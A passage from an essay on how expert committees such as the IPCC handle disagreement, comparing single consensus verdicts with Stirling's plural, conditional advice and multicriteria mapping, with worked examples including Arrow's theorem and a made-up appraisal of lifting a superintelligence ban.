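| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5 | None given |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 | About 3 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | None given |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4 | 3 |

The last three rows are what the IPCC calls "likely" ranges. In 2021 the IPCC also gave a wider "very likely" range of 2 to 5 °C. It could narrow the "likely" range because researchers had combined several kinds of evidence, including records of ancient climates and observed warming since the nineteenth century, and so relied less on climate models.

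A defender of the IPCC can point out that a range may stay the same because the evidence does not justify changing it. The IPCC raised the lower end in 2007 and put it back in 2013, which suggests it was able to change the range. The latest likely range also falls entirely within Charney's.

None of this rules out anchoring before 2001, since experts can keep a roughly correct number for the wrong reasons. A better test is to ask experts separately and compare their answers with the published text. The researchers Granger Morgan and David Keith did this in 1995 with 16 leading US climate scientists. They found more disagreement than consensus documents usually conveyed, except about climate sensitivity. Their result supports the general claim that consensus documents understate disagreement, but not the example its proponents use most often.

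### Twenty-nine analyses of the same data

Competent scientists can disagree even when they have the same evidence. De Pryck and Hulme cite an experiment on this that Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published in 2018. They gave 29 teams, of 61 analysts in total, the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered about 2,000 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain.

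Each team chose its own statistical method and decided which other facts about players and referees to take into account, such as a player's position. The teams settled on 21 different combinations of these facts. Before finishing, they commented on one another's methods without seeing the results.

The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone made no difference and 2 means that dark-skinned players had twice the odds of a red card. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link between darker skin and red cards, and nine did not. The analysts' expertise and prior beliefs explained little of the variation.

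If only one of these teams had done the study, readers would have seen one answer without knowing that another competent team might have reached a different one. However, no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, and the highest estimates were very imprecise. A committee that reported a modest effect of uncertain size would have summarised the results fairly well.

The experiment shows that experts can disagree for legitimate reasons that are invisible in any one analysis. The experts did not have to agree, so the experiment cannot show that committees hide such disagreements. It also covered only one question, about football, and the spread of answers could be larger or smaller in other fields. For questions about future AI systems, experts would not even have a common dataset.

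### What IPCC authors report

Bremer and Wagner (2025) interviewed nine IPCC authors between October 2024 and January 2025 for *A Model at its Limits*. The interviewees explained that some individual climate models include the extreme conditions the world has recently experienced, but that the IPCC leaves out these extremes when it combines results from many models into a summary view.

Bremer and Wagner call this attitude "epistemic conservatism". Authors give priority to the findings they are most certain of. This seems prudent for a scientist, but the resulting assessment can encourage governments to take too few precautions, because a possible disaster may justify precautions even when nobody knows how likely it is.

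Bremer and Wagner describe the work as a pilot study. Five of the nine interviewees had worked on physical science, six were men and six were based in Europe. The article blends their accounts into one narrative, so readers cannot tell how many made any particular point. But the interviewees were very experienced, and four had contributed to all six assessments. They were also not simply hostile to the process. Bremer and Wagner suggest that getting every participating government to agree on the state of climate knowledge is arguably the IPCC's more significant achievement.

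All of this evidence has a selection problem. Critics picked the sea-level and climate-sensitivity cases because something seemed to have gone wrong, so cases where consensus worked well are underrepresented. The people involved also overlap. Oppenheimer helped write the original criticism of the sea-level projections, the reply to Solomon and the later study of what happened. Bremer and Wagner interpret their interviews partly through van der Sluijs's work on anchoring.

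The critics' cases mostly concern dangers that the IPCC understated, but it has also overstated some. The same 2007 assessment made the badly wrong claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. O'Reilly and her co-authors acknowledge that researchers would need to study many more cases before deciding which way of handling disagreement works best. Ideally, somebody would pick findings at random from many assessments and privately ask the scientists who wrote them what they had believed. The cases so far show that consensus assessments can obscure important disagreement, but nobody knows how often they do.

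### How a single verdict narrows choices

Stirling's argument about policy would apply even if every committee reported its disagreements honestly. He calls it "closing down" when an assessment is used to justify one course of action, and "opening up" when it shows how the best course changes with the assumptions. Much depends on framing, which means choosing the question, options and comparisons before the experts weigh any evidence.

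For example, suppose a company applies to sell a new pesticide. Experts expect it to poison six farm workers a year, and the legal limit is ten. The product now in use poisons eight, while rotating crops to keep pests down would harm one. If the regulator asks "is this safe?", the answer is yes, because six is below the limit, and the company gets its licence. If it asks "is this worse than what we have now?", the answer is no, and the company still gets its licence. But if it asks "what is safest?", the experts will recommend crop rotation, which was not part of the application.

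The experts in this example agree on every number, so a unanimous report would hide no dissent, but the regulator still gets different advice depending on what it asks. The condition in the Statement on Superintelligence is based on the question "is this safe?" Scientists could meet it without comparing superintelligence with other ways to get the same benefits, such as less general AI systems.

A narrow choice can also be hard to undo. Stirling points out that societies often become locked in to one technology, as they did with the QWERTY keyboard and the light-water nuclear reactor. Investment in one path takes money and attention from the others. An option that experts left out of their first comparison may be far more expensive to adopt later.

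#### The 63 energy studies

Stirling's main evidence is a comparison of 63 studies that put a price on the health and environmental damage caused by different energy technologies. Governments use such studies to find out which technologies do the least harm. Many of the studies gave tiny margins of error or none, and policy reports commonly presented the findings as if there were little doubt about them.

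Stirling compared the studies and found that their results differed by many orders of magnitude, although all were peer-reviewed and equally authoritative. The ranges for different technologies overlapped so much that they could support almost any ranking. A minister who already favoured one technology could therefore cite a respectable study and describe the decision as based on science.

The comparison is good evidence that the individual studies were overconfident, but weaker evidence that scientists cannot rank the technologies. For example, one study might put the damage from coal at 2 cents per unit of electricity and from wind at 0.2 cents, while another, which places a higher value on human health, might find 30 cents for coal and 3 cents for wind. The ranges across both studies would overlap, at 2 to 30 cents for coal and 0.2 to 3 cents for wind, even though each study found coal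 ten times worse.

Overlapping ranges can therefore exaggerate how much experts disagree about the ranking. Studies may also differ because they examine different power stations, or because one includes mining and another does not. A defender of consensus could reasonably say that this is why governments need assessments, since a good panel would work out which differences matter and discard the worst studies. Stirling would want the panel to publish the differences that remained. To justify that, he needs to show only that some reasonable assumptions change the ranking, but the overlap alone does not prove that they do.

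#### Carbon removal in climate scenarios

The choice of scenarios can limit a debate too. Oppenheimer and his co-authors complained in 2007 that the IPCC's standard emissions scenarios were meant to represent the published literature and not the full range of possible futures. Researchers already knew of pathways outside the range these scenarios covered.

A later dispute concerned carbon removal, or taking carbon dioxide out of the air. One method is to grow plants, burn them for energy and store the resulting carbon dioxide underground. For the fifth assessment, IPCC authors reviewed scenarios that limited warming to 2 °C. Most relied on this method, although nobody had used it on anything like the necessary scale. The models behind the scenarios calculated the cheapest way to meet the target. Because they discounted future costs, removing carbon late in the century looked cheap compared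 with cutting emissions quickly.

Critics, including the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters, argued that relying on carbon removal was a gamble. This reliance made the target seem achievable with slower emissions cuts, and politicians heard less about alternatives such as using much less energy. The scenarios assumed carbon removal from the start, so experts could agree on what the scenarios showed without debating whether that assumption was wise.

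Defenders reply that the IPCC reviews scenarios that other researchers publish and does not recommend any of them. In its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, it also set out four contrasting pathways. One cut energy demand sharply and removed no carbon dioxide by burning plants for energy and storing the carbon, while another removed nearly 1,200 billion tonnes that way by 2100. Presenting several options together, as Stirling recommends, made the choice much easier to see, and the IPCC did this in a report that governments approved by consensus.

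#### Consensus in Dutch politics

Critics who argue that a single verdict narrows policy also need to show how it affects politicians. Van der Sluijs and colleagues describe an analysis of twenty years of climate debates in the Dutch parliament. Members from across the political spectrum repeatedly asked about scientific uncertainty. The government consistently replied that uncertainties existed, but that its policy followed the IPCC's reports and the precautionary principle.

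This helped sustain broad political agreement on climate policy for a long time, which many people would count as a success. Van der Sluijs and his colleagues think it also prevented a full political debate. Opponents learned that they could best influence the policy by attacking the science, so they magnified the IPCC's uncertainties and mistakes. The researchers think the consensus approach politicized climate science, although it was meant to keep politics out.

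They also note that the IPCC's reports did not reduce political conflict in the United States, where the climate debate was largely stuck. Dutch ministers could use the IPCC to limit the range of debate because most parties accepted its authority, but American politicians could not rely on such acceptance. So how far a verdict narrows a debate depends partly on how many people accept it.

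## The case for plural, conditional advice

When the evidence supports several conclusions, Stirling wants expert committees to give plural, conditional advice instead of merging their members' views into one. Advice is plural if it gives an even-handed account of several reasonable interpretations, and conditional if it also states the question, assumptions, values or intentions behind each one. A report that only listed five experts' opinions would be plural but not conditional, and readers could not tell why the experts disagreed.

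In Stirling's experience of setting standards for toxic substances, committees often spend hours negotiating a single interpretation. He thinks it would often be more accurate and useful to accept the disagreement and document the reasons for it. Suppose one toxicologist recommends a limit of 1 unit for a chemical because children may be more sensitive than the adults in the available studies. Another assumes they are not and recommends 10. The committee could split the difference at 5, but neither assumption supports that figure. If it instead publishes both limits with their assumptions, the minister can see what the choice involves and researchers can see what to study next.

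### Methods for each state of knowledge

Stirling arranges his four states of knowledge in a grid, the "uncertainty matrix", by how confident people are about the possible outcomes and about their probabilities. He matches each state to suitable methods.

| State | Confident about outcomes? | Confident about probabilities? | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Yes | Yes | Risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis |
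| Uncertainty | Yes | No | Scenarios, ranges, sensitivity tests, decision rules |
| Ambiguity | No | Yes | Multicriteria mapping, Q-method, scenario workshops, public deliberation |
| Ignorance | No | No | Reversible and flexible choices, pursuing several options at once |

In a sensitivity test, analysts change one assumption at a time to see whether the answer changes. In Q-method, people sort statements by how much they agree with them, and researchers look for groups who sort them in similar ways. In multicriteria mapping, people score and weight options by their own criteria. The methods for ignorance make it easier to change course if a choice turns out badly, and do not involve prediction.

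Stirling (2012) adds in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that the grid describes people's subjective view of their own knowledge. Two experts could reasonably put the same problem in different rows.

A decision rule is a stated procedure that turns expert judgements into an action. Stirling mentions rules that need no probabilities, which a simple example can illustrate. A coastal town can build no sea wall, a low one or a high one, and scientists have two interpretations of the evidence on ice sheets. The table shows the total cost of the wall and any flooding, in millions of pounds:

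| | Sea rises a little | Sea rises a lot |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 10 | 100 |
| Low wall | 20 | 60 |
| High wall | 40 | 40 |

If the town wants a chance of the best possible outcome, it should build nothing. If it wants to limit the worst case, it should build the high wall, which never costs more than £40 million. If it wants to minimise regret, the gap between what it pays and what it would have paid with perfect foresight, it should build the low wall. The most it could regret is £20 million with the low wall, £30 million with the high wall and £60 million with no wall. Experts who disagree about the ice sheets could still agree on the entire table.

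Some statisticians reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018), in *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, describe the Bayesian view that subjective probability is the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes. A Bayesian would ask how likely a large rise is. Building nothing has the lowest expected cost if the chance is below 20%, the low wall if it is between 20% and 50%, and the high wall if it is above 50%. Other probability theorists reply that there may be no firm basis for any such probability. The town's advisers could publish the two thresholds without settling this dispute, and let the council judge where the probability lies. A Bayesian could accept this kind of conditional advice.

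### What Arrow's theorem shows

Stirling also argues, more ambitiously, that when people disagree about which outcomes matter, scientific analysis is not guaranteed to lead to a unique policy answer. He says this was shown by "Nobel-winning work in rational choice", a reference to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. He concludes that definitive science-based decisions are "a fundamental contradiction in terms".

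Suppose three advisers rank three sources of electricity:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | Wind | Nuclear | Gas |
| Adviser 2 | Nuclear | Gas | Wind |
| Adviser 3 | Gas | Wind | Nuclear |

Two of the three prefer wind to nuclear, two prefer nuclear to gas, and two prefer gas to wind. The majority's preferences go round in a circle, so the group has no best option. Other voting methods avoid the circle but have faults of their own. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all these conditions:

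- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever the members' own rankings are.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order for any two options depends only on how members rank those two.
- No single member's preferences always prevail.

The theorem is about rankings, so it doesn't apply to factual estimates, such as how many birds a wind farm will kill. Majority voting can still give a consistent result if the options lie along a line, like possible tax rates, and each adviser has a favourite and prefers rates closer to it on either side. Advisers could also avoid the problem by scoring the options on a common scale and adding up the scores. But building that scale would require a value judgement about how a human death compares with a lost meadow.

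The theorem applies beyond committees, because criteria can take the place of voters. If three crops rank in a different order on each of cost, health and wildlife, a scientist working alone has the same difficulty combining the rankings.

Arrow's result therefore supports the modest conclusion that no neutral formula will always turn conflicting rankings into one, so somebody has to choose the formula. Stirling made a similar claim in 2012 when he wrote that no general form of analysis "can guarantee uniquely optimal answers across specific cases". That claim is much weaker than calling science-based decisions a contradiction in terms.

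He makes a better argument in the 2012 paper, and it does not depend on a theorem. He asks what kind of expertise could settle the relative importance of harm to adults and children, or to present and future generations. Scientists can estimate each harm, but they cannot measure how much weight it deserves. This problem arises even in a choice between two options, which Arrow's theorem does not cover.

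### Nine votes and one interest rate

Experts can publish their disagreements and still reach a decision. Stirling's example is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the UK's main interest rate. Its nine members, five from the Bank and four from outside, decide by majority vote, and the governor has a casting vote in a tie. The Bank publishes how each member voted and why. Stirling asks why science advice does not normally work this way.

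In August 2025, four members voted to cut the rate from 4.25% to 4%, four voted to leave it unchanged, and one, Alan Taylor, wanted to cut it to 3.75%. No option had a majority, so they voted again. Taylor switched to the smaller cut, which passed by five votes to four. The four who opposed it were more worried that high inflation would persist. Banks and borrowers got a single interest rate, and the minutes showed how close the decision had been.

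The committee has some advantages that most scientific panels lack. The government gives it a target of 2% inflation, so its members mostly disagree about how to reach that target. Interest rates run from low to high, which makes a circle like the one in the electricity example unlikely. The committee also meets eight times a year and can reverse a mistake. Experts advising on superintelligence would have no agreed target, and some mistakes could be irreversible.

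The committee also makes the decision itself, whereas most scientific panels only advise. A panel that copied the committee's procedure could publish its members' votes and reasons, but a minister would still need a way to choose between their views.

### The 2003 GM Science Review

Stirling's other British example is the GM Science Review, a government review of genetically modified crops that the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, commissioned in May 2002. Stirling served on the review panel. In *The GM Science Review* (2003), Howard Dalton, the panel's deputy chair, lists about two dozen members, including employees of the biotechnology companies Monsanto and Syngenta, a conservationist from the bird charity RSPB and a researcher from an organic farming centre. For each topic, the panel asked what range of views existed, how good the evidence was, whether scientists generally agreed,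 and whether the gaps in their knowledge mattered.

The first report of the GM Science Review Panel (2003) covered 17 topics and drew on 600 scientific papers, according to BioWorld. The panel judged that the GM crops already on the market posed a very low risk to human health, and that GM crops were very unlikely to invade the countryside. But it had too little information to predict how herbicide-tolerant crops would affect weeds and the wildlife that depends on them. It found no scientific case for ruling out all GM crops and recommended judging them case by case.

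Stirling recalls that people described the report as "neither a red nor a green light", but it was still of practical use. The panel's chair, David King, told the BBC that the moratorium on planting GM crops should stay in place for now (*GM scientists 'know too little' on wildlife*, 2003).

The report was also unanimous, according to The Independent's *The GM plot*. People who disagreed about GM crops agreed on a description of the evidence and its gaps. Stirling thinks the format helped, because critics and supporters could express different interpretations without having to settle on one.

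Other members' recollections, in the Open University's *GM:Science review panel*, support part of this account. Mark Avery of the RSPB thought the reports were fair, although the meetings were long and "we argued". Simon Bright, formerly of Syngenta, gave much of the credit to King, who he said would point out where opposing members' views converged. This sounds like skilful consensus-seeking, so it is hard to know how much the plural format contributed.

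One member, Carlo Leifert, resigned a month before publication. He told Times Higher Education that the review was heading towards concluding there was "nothing to worry about" and was ignoring too many issues. Another member, Philip Dale, replied that Leifert had left before any real dialogue. Pete Riley, who led the campaign against GM at Friends of the Earth, thought King had handled the differing views "reasonably well".

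Stirling himself came under pressure. He learned that someone had approached a senior official at a major research funder and disparaged his work because of his scepticism on the panel. This person was not a panel member, according to the draft minutes in GMWatch's *Another Science Review Panelist complains of pressure and intimidation*. King deplored such behaviour and put the complaint on record.

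Stirling cites the episode as evidence that plural methods make political pressure more visible. But the pressure became visible because he complained and King recorded it, which could also have happened on a panel seeking a single verdict. Stirling wrote in 2010 that nobody had repeated the experiment.

### Minority reports and expert elicitation

A panel member in Leifert's position might prefer to stay and write a minority report. De Pryck and Hulme describe an argument that the IPCC should help dissenters write such reports, because a visible, credible minority would show that the process was fair. They also report a comparison with courts, whose rulings can carry authority without being unanimous.

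Publishing a majority and a minority report is a small change for most committees, but it works best when there are two camps. If experts hold five different views, each report will hide some disagreement. The reports are conditional only if both sides explain their assumptions. People who were not on the panel also cannot write a report.

Structured expert elicitation can measure disagreement before anyone negotiates over it. An organiser precisely defines a quantity, such as sea level rise by 2100 if emissions follow a certain path. Each expert privately gives an estimate, a range and their reasons. In some versions, the experts then discuss their answers and revise them in private. The organiser can publish all the answers or combine them into one.

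Stirling, Hayes and Delborne point out that formal elicitation can expose differences that ordinary language hides, as when two people both call a risk "negligible" but have very different probabilities in mind. Elicitation also produces predictions that people can later check. De Pryck and Hulme suggest it would have helped in the dispute over the IPCC's 2007 sea-level projections, because planners could have seen how high individual experts thought the sea might rise.

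Combining experts' answers can hide their disagreement. If five experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and five put it at 99%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. Publishing the individual answers avoids this.

Elicitation also requires a well-defined question. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a European Food Safety Authority methods document, treats the uncertainty of an ill-defined question as unquantifiable. Experts could not usefully estimate the probability that superintelligence will be "safe" until someone had defined "safe". Even then, assessors may know of an uncertainty that they cannot quantify and must describe separately.

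### Maps of policy pathways

Elicitation can show what experts expect to happen, but governments also need to know what they could do about it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, propose that experts act as mapmakers and politicians as navigators. Ottmar Edenhofer is an economist who co-chaired the IPCC working group on cutting emissions for the fifth assessment. The proposed process has five steps:

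1. Experts and people affected by a problem define it together, along with the possible goals. If they disagree, they explore several definitions.
2. They identify policies that could achieve the goals and trace the practical consequences, including side effects.
3. The experts publish several alternative pathways, with the important assumptions, value judgements and uncertainties behind them.
4. The public debates the pathways, and politicians choose one.
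5. Researchers later study what the policy actually did, and use the results to begin the next assessment.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch base this on the philosophy of John Dewey, who held that people cannot judge a goal separately from the consequences of pursuing it. Their example is a government that wants to keep global warming below 2 °C as cheaply as possible, using carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. The cheapest route might involve burning a lot of plant material for energy. Growing the plants could take so much land that food prices rise and more greenhouse gases are emitted. The assessment would then have to include food security among the goals, and people might even reconsider the 2 °C target.

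This goes further than stating the values behind each option, because Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect people to change some of their values as they learn what the options involve. Experts would still seek consensus, but only on whether the account of each pathway was consistent and scientifically sound. Politicians would be responsible for negotiating a political consensus.

Producing this kind of advice would take an immense amount of work. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say it would require many more studies of how existing climate policies have performed, and merging two of the IPCC's three working groups. They suggest offering academic credit to researchers, who often prefer to work within their own disciplines. Governments may also resist, since many do not want experts to evaluate their policies.

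### Who chooses the views and the pathways

Any panel that publishes several views has to decide which ones to include. Golinelli's *Keep it complex?* describes a discussion of Stirling's article among research students at the University of Sheffield, who wondered how readers would judge the credibility of competing claims. A few scientists, for example, raise concerns about vaccine safety that the vast majority reject. The students worried that if an official report gave those concerns legitimacy, people might take serious risks with their health.

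Stirling asks for "reasonable" interpretations but gives no test of what is reasonable. The other procedures offer parts of such a test. The GM panel examined the quality of the evidence, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch would have experts check each pathway. Making people state their assumptions also helps, because others can then see whether a view depends on something that good evidence contradicts. For familiar vaccines, there are usually enough data to treat the question as one of risk, and Stirling accepts conventional methods for the epidemiology of familiar diseases.

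A panel should also report roughly how many specialists hold each view. Otherwise, lay readers could mistake a lone dissenter for half the field. Somebody will still have to decide whether to include borderline views. If the panel publishes its reasons for leaving a view out, people who disagree can at least challenge the decision.

Officials may also find plural advice hard to use. When Stirling and his colleagues mapped several advisers' views of GM crops, civil servants told him that such results would be "absolutely no use" in practical policymaking. But the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, liked having the alternatives laid out. Her reaction shows that some politicians welcome such advice, but it doesn't show that they make better decisions with it.

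The interest-rate committee and the sea-wall example suggest that people can act on conflicting views if they have a decision rule. Without one, a minister could pick the most convenient interpretation. Stirling accepts that such choices would be political, but thinks they would be more honest than claiming that science required a particular policy. A minister who chose the optimistic interpretation would have to defend its assumptions in public. Some officials may prefer a single verdict because it lets them blame the experts if things go wrong.

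The people who map policy pathways also have power, because they choose which ones to include. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". No assessment can cover every pathway, so Edenhofer and Kowarsch would involve politicians and others with a stake in the choice, and make sure that the selected pathways reflected the main political disputes.

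Their own example shows how difficult this is. They say that Edenhofer's working group partly followed their model in its 2014 report, which compared different levels of ambition for climate policy. But most of the 2 °C scenarios in that report relied on large-scale carbon removal, which shows that a map can include many policy options that depend on the same doubtful assumption.

In his 2012 paper, Stirling warns that public participation can close down a debate as effectively as a narrow risk assessment if organisers push participants towards a settled verdict. Stirling, Hayes and Delborne would involve people before anyone fixes the list of options, and pay particular attention to those with no commercial interest in the technology. They point out that regulators around the world often assess genetically modified seeds without considering alternatives that offer companies less profit,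 such as breeding programmes run with farmers or open-source seed sharing. Mapmakers could make such omissions easier to spot by listing the options they left out and explaining why.

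## How multicriteria mapping works

Multicriteria mapping (MCM) lets participants add their own options, which reduces the mapmakers' power over the list. *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) describes the current version, which uses a web-based program. Researchers usually interview participants one at a time. An interview has five steps: choosing options, defining criteria, scoring, weighting, and reviewing the resulting ranks. It usually takes about two hours, and participants can return to an earlier step at any time. Researchers can then trace differences between participants' rankings to particular criteria, scores or weights.

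### Choosing options and criteria

The organisers start with a shared goal, worded so that no side finds it biased. One of the manual's examples is "how can this city manage its waste in more sustainable ways?" If the organisers instead asked where the city should build its next incinerator, people who wanted the city to produce less waste would have nothing to appraise.

The organisers then define a few core options, which every participant must appraise so that the answers can be compared. For members of the public, Coburn and colleagues suggest a maximum of six. Organisers should also ask what the most obvious missing option is. They recruit people with views as varied as possible, including likely winners and losers from each option, and ask early recruits whom they have overlooked.

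Participants can add options they think are missing from the list. If they dislike how the organisers describe a core option, they score it as written and add their own version beside it. Usually only one person scores an added option, so researchers cannot compare these options across interviews, but they learn what the core list lacked.

Participants also choose their own criteria. Three or four are enough to start with, and about twelve is the practical limit. The manual generally advises organisers against supplying a list, because it might steer people. Criteria should overlap as little as possible. For example, someone who has already listed "cost to industry" should define "cost to society" to exclude it, so that the same money isn't counted twice. Every criterion applies to every option, so participants can't exempt an option they favour from a criterion on which it would score badly.

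### Ruling an option out on principle

Most criteria allow trade-offs. A participant might accept a higher cost in return for better public health, for example. But some people believe certain things are wrong whatever the benefits, and they can't express that with a low score. MCM lets them define a "principle", under which each option is either acceptable or unacceptable. An option that fails any principle appears as "ruled out" in that person's results, however well it does on everything else.

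Participants can rule out options on principle before they score anything. A resident of the city who believes nobody should send toxic waste to a poorer country might enter this as a principle, mark the export option as unacceptable and give her reason. She would then score recycling, landfill and incineration in the usual way. A principle can also set a threshold. Another resident might reject any option likely to kill more than one person a year, but be willing to trade smaller risks against cost.

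Many economists consider absolute rules like these irrational. Coburn and colleagues reply that dictionaries use one, because a word beginning with A comes before a word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. This shows that an absolute rule can be consistent, but it may still be unwise. For example, refusing every option that might kill a person would rule out surgery.

### Scores, weights and the formula

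Participants give each option a pessimistic and an optimistic score under each criterion, usually from 1 to 100, with higher scores for better performance. A wide gap between the two may mean that the participant lacks information, that the result will vary from place to place, or that it depends on an assumption. For example, a participant might give a new pesticide rule 20 if farmers ignore it and 70 if they obey it. The interviewer writes down these reasons, which are at least as important as the numbers, according to the manual.

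Equal gaps between scores should represent equal differences in value, so a rise from 40 to 50 should matter to the participant as much as a rise from 80 to 90. Raw data rarely have this property. An extra pound, for example, matters less to a millionaire than to someone with only a hundred pounds, so participants must use their own judgement to convert a cost into a score.

Participants next weight the criteria. A weight should reflect how much the participant cares about the difference between the worst and best options on a criterion, not how important the subject is in general. If the options have nearly the same effect on health but one costs ten times as much as another, cost could reasonably get the larger weight, even though most people would say that health matters more than cost.

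The program works out an option's value by multiplying its score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adding up the results:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here *s* is a score, *w* is a weight, *n* is the number of criteria, and the weights add up to 1. The program does the calculation once with the pessimistic scores and once with the optimistic ones, so each option gets a range.

Before adding anything up, it rescales the scores so that the lowest score on each criterion becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

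s = (raw score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

This lets people use different scales for different criteria, but it has an odd side effect. In the next table, a participant gives cost a weight of 0.6 and health a weight of 0.4, compares two crops, and then adds a third. For simplicity, each crop has only one score per criterion.

| | Cost score | Health score | Value with two crops | Value with three crops |
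|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop X | 60 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Crop Y | 40 | 70 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Crop Z | 0 | 55 | n/a | 0.2 |

Adding crop Z, which comes last, moves Y ahead of X, although the participant has not changed their mind about either. This breaks the condition in Arrow's theorem that the order of two options should depend only on those two. Crop Z has stretched the range of cost scores from 20 points to 60, so the participant needs to triple the weight on cost relative to health, which puts X ahead again. An interviewer who lets people add options late in the session should ask them to check their weights.

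Finally, the participant looks at a chart of the ranks and says whether anything is surprising. They can also try other weights. According to the manual, participants who want to change their scores should give a concrete reason, but interviewers should not stop them, even when they suspect someone of trying to push a favourite to the top. The notes are the main protection against this, because other people can use them to judge whether the reasons are good.

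### The study of genetically modified crops

The first MCM project began in June 1998, and *Rethinking risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 1999) reported the results. GeneWatch, a pressure group whose director was Sue Mayer, co-ordinated the project, and the food company Unilever paid for it.

Midgley and Reynolds (2001) give an outside account of the study in *Operational Research and Environmental Management*. The study's twelve participants were all prominent in the British debate over GM crops, and their views ranged from strongly in favour to strongly opposed. Two were academic scientists, two were government safety advisers, four came from religious and public interest groups, and four from the farming and food industries.

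The researchers defined six ways of producing oilseed rape. Three used no GM crops: organic farming, conventional farming, and integrated pest management, which combines several pest control methods to reduce pesticide use. The other three used a GM variety that could survive weedkiller, with separate labelling, monitoring after release, or voluntary limits on where farmers grew it. Official risk assessments rarely compared alternatives in this way.

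Nine participants added 17 options. Seven tightened or combined the controls on GM crops, and five included GM crops in organic farming or integrated pest management. The researchers had treated those systems as alternatives to GM crops, so those five options did not fit the way they had divided up the subject.

Participants came up with 117 criteria, about ten each. The researchers sorted these into six groups: environment, agriculture, health, social issues, economics and everything else. *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) argues that official procedures neglect many possible effects of a technology. The criteria support this, since many fell outside the scope of a normal risk assessment.

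The study was meant to show how the GM crop's performance changed from one perspective to another, not to pronounce on whether the crop was safe or desirable. After the interviews, the researchers tested each person's ranking by multiplying and dividing the weight on each group of criteria by three. No participant asked to change their weights as a result. Some participants cared much more about uncertainty than others did. In their 2004 *Response to Derek Burke and others*, Stirling and Mayer cite the study as evidence that members of scientific advisory committees have "radically divergent views" about which issues to include and how to prioritise them.

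Support for diversity, meaning the use of several farming systems at once, was the finding that held most widely across perspectives. To examine it, the researchers added diversity as an extra criterion and measured it with the Shannon–Wiener index, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each system's share. Three systems with equal shares would score 1.10, while shares of 90%, 5% and 5% would score 0.39. The researchers then gave diversity more and more weight to see how the best mix changed. People on opposite sides of the GM debate could both accept a mixture, perhaps because it left room for the system each preferred. But the researchers introduced this criterion, so the agreement is less striking than if the participants had thought of it themselves.

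This was the study that civil servants dismissed and Mo Mowlam welcomed. Stirling concluded that some of the people around the minister were the obstacle. Only Stirling has given an account of these conversations, and he had an interest in the method's success. He also says Unilever's backing helped get the government's attention, so a similar study without a powerful sponsor might never have reached a minister.

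New evidence could change such a map. British researchers later ran field trials and reported in 2003 that growing GM oilseed rape and beet was worse for wildlife than growing conventional varieties, while growing GM maize was better. Participants could have used these results to narrow the gap between their pessimistic and optimistic scores for wildlife. Some scientists complained that the trials should have compared the GM crops with weedkiller-resistant varieties produced by ordinary breeding. In an MCM interview, they could have added those varieties as options.

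### Antimicrobial resistance in Europe

The method has since spread to other subjects. The University of Sussex's web page *Multicriteria Mapping* lists studies of obesity, hydrogen energy, geoengineering and university policy. In a 2021 study covering six European countries, Josie Coburn and colleagues compared policies to encourage the development and use of diagnostic tests. These tests can help to manage antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them.

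The manual uses results from what appears to be the same project to explain a newer way of combining interviews. For each participant, the researchers compare every pair of options, checking whether one beats the other on both its pessimistic and optimistic totals and measuring how far apart the two ranges are. They then add up these results for each option to get a "merit order" for the whole group.

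The ranking of six policies stayed broadly the same when the researchers separated the participants by country. The clearest exception was a policy labelled "protected market", which Greek participants, and to some extent Dutch ones, rated notably higher than German, Spanish and British participants did. A single European ranking would have hidden this difference. An official planning a common policy would want to know why the Greeks liked this option, and could look for the reasons in the interview notes.

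A merit order is still a single ranking, even if researchers produce it with more care than a simple average. If they published it without the breakdown, they would close down the debate in the way Stirling criticises.

### An invented example: whether to lift a superintelligence ban

The scores in this example are made up to show the arithmetic. Suppose a ban on superintelligence is in force, and two participants, A and B, are considering whether to keep it, lift it in stages or lift it completely. They use two criteria, safety and benefits, and agree on every score. Each cell gives the pessimistic score and then the optimistic one.

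| | Safety | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ban | 80–95 | 10–30 |
| Staged lifting | 40–80 | 40–60 |
| Full lifting | 10–70 | 60–95 |

A gives safety a weight of 0.8 and benefits 0.2. B gives safety 0.3 and benefits 0.7. For A, the pessimistic total for keeping the ban is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 66, and the optimistic total is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 30 = 82. The other totals follow in the same way:

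| | A (safety 0.8, benefits 0.2) | B (safety 0.3, benefits 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ban | 66–82 | 31–49.5 |
| Staged lifting | 40–76 | 40–66 |
| Full lifting | 20–75 | 45–87.5 |

Both criteria run from 10 to 95, so the program's rescaling would change these numbers but not their order.

A ranks keeping the ban first, staged lifting second and full lifting last, and B ranks them in the reverse order. Neither ranking changes between the pessimistic and optimistic totals. A and B agree on every score, so their whole disagreement comes from the weights, and further research on AI safety could not settle it.

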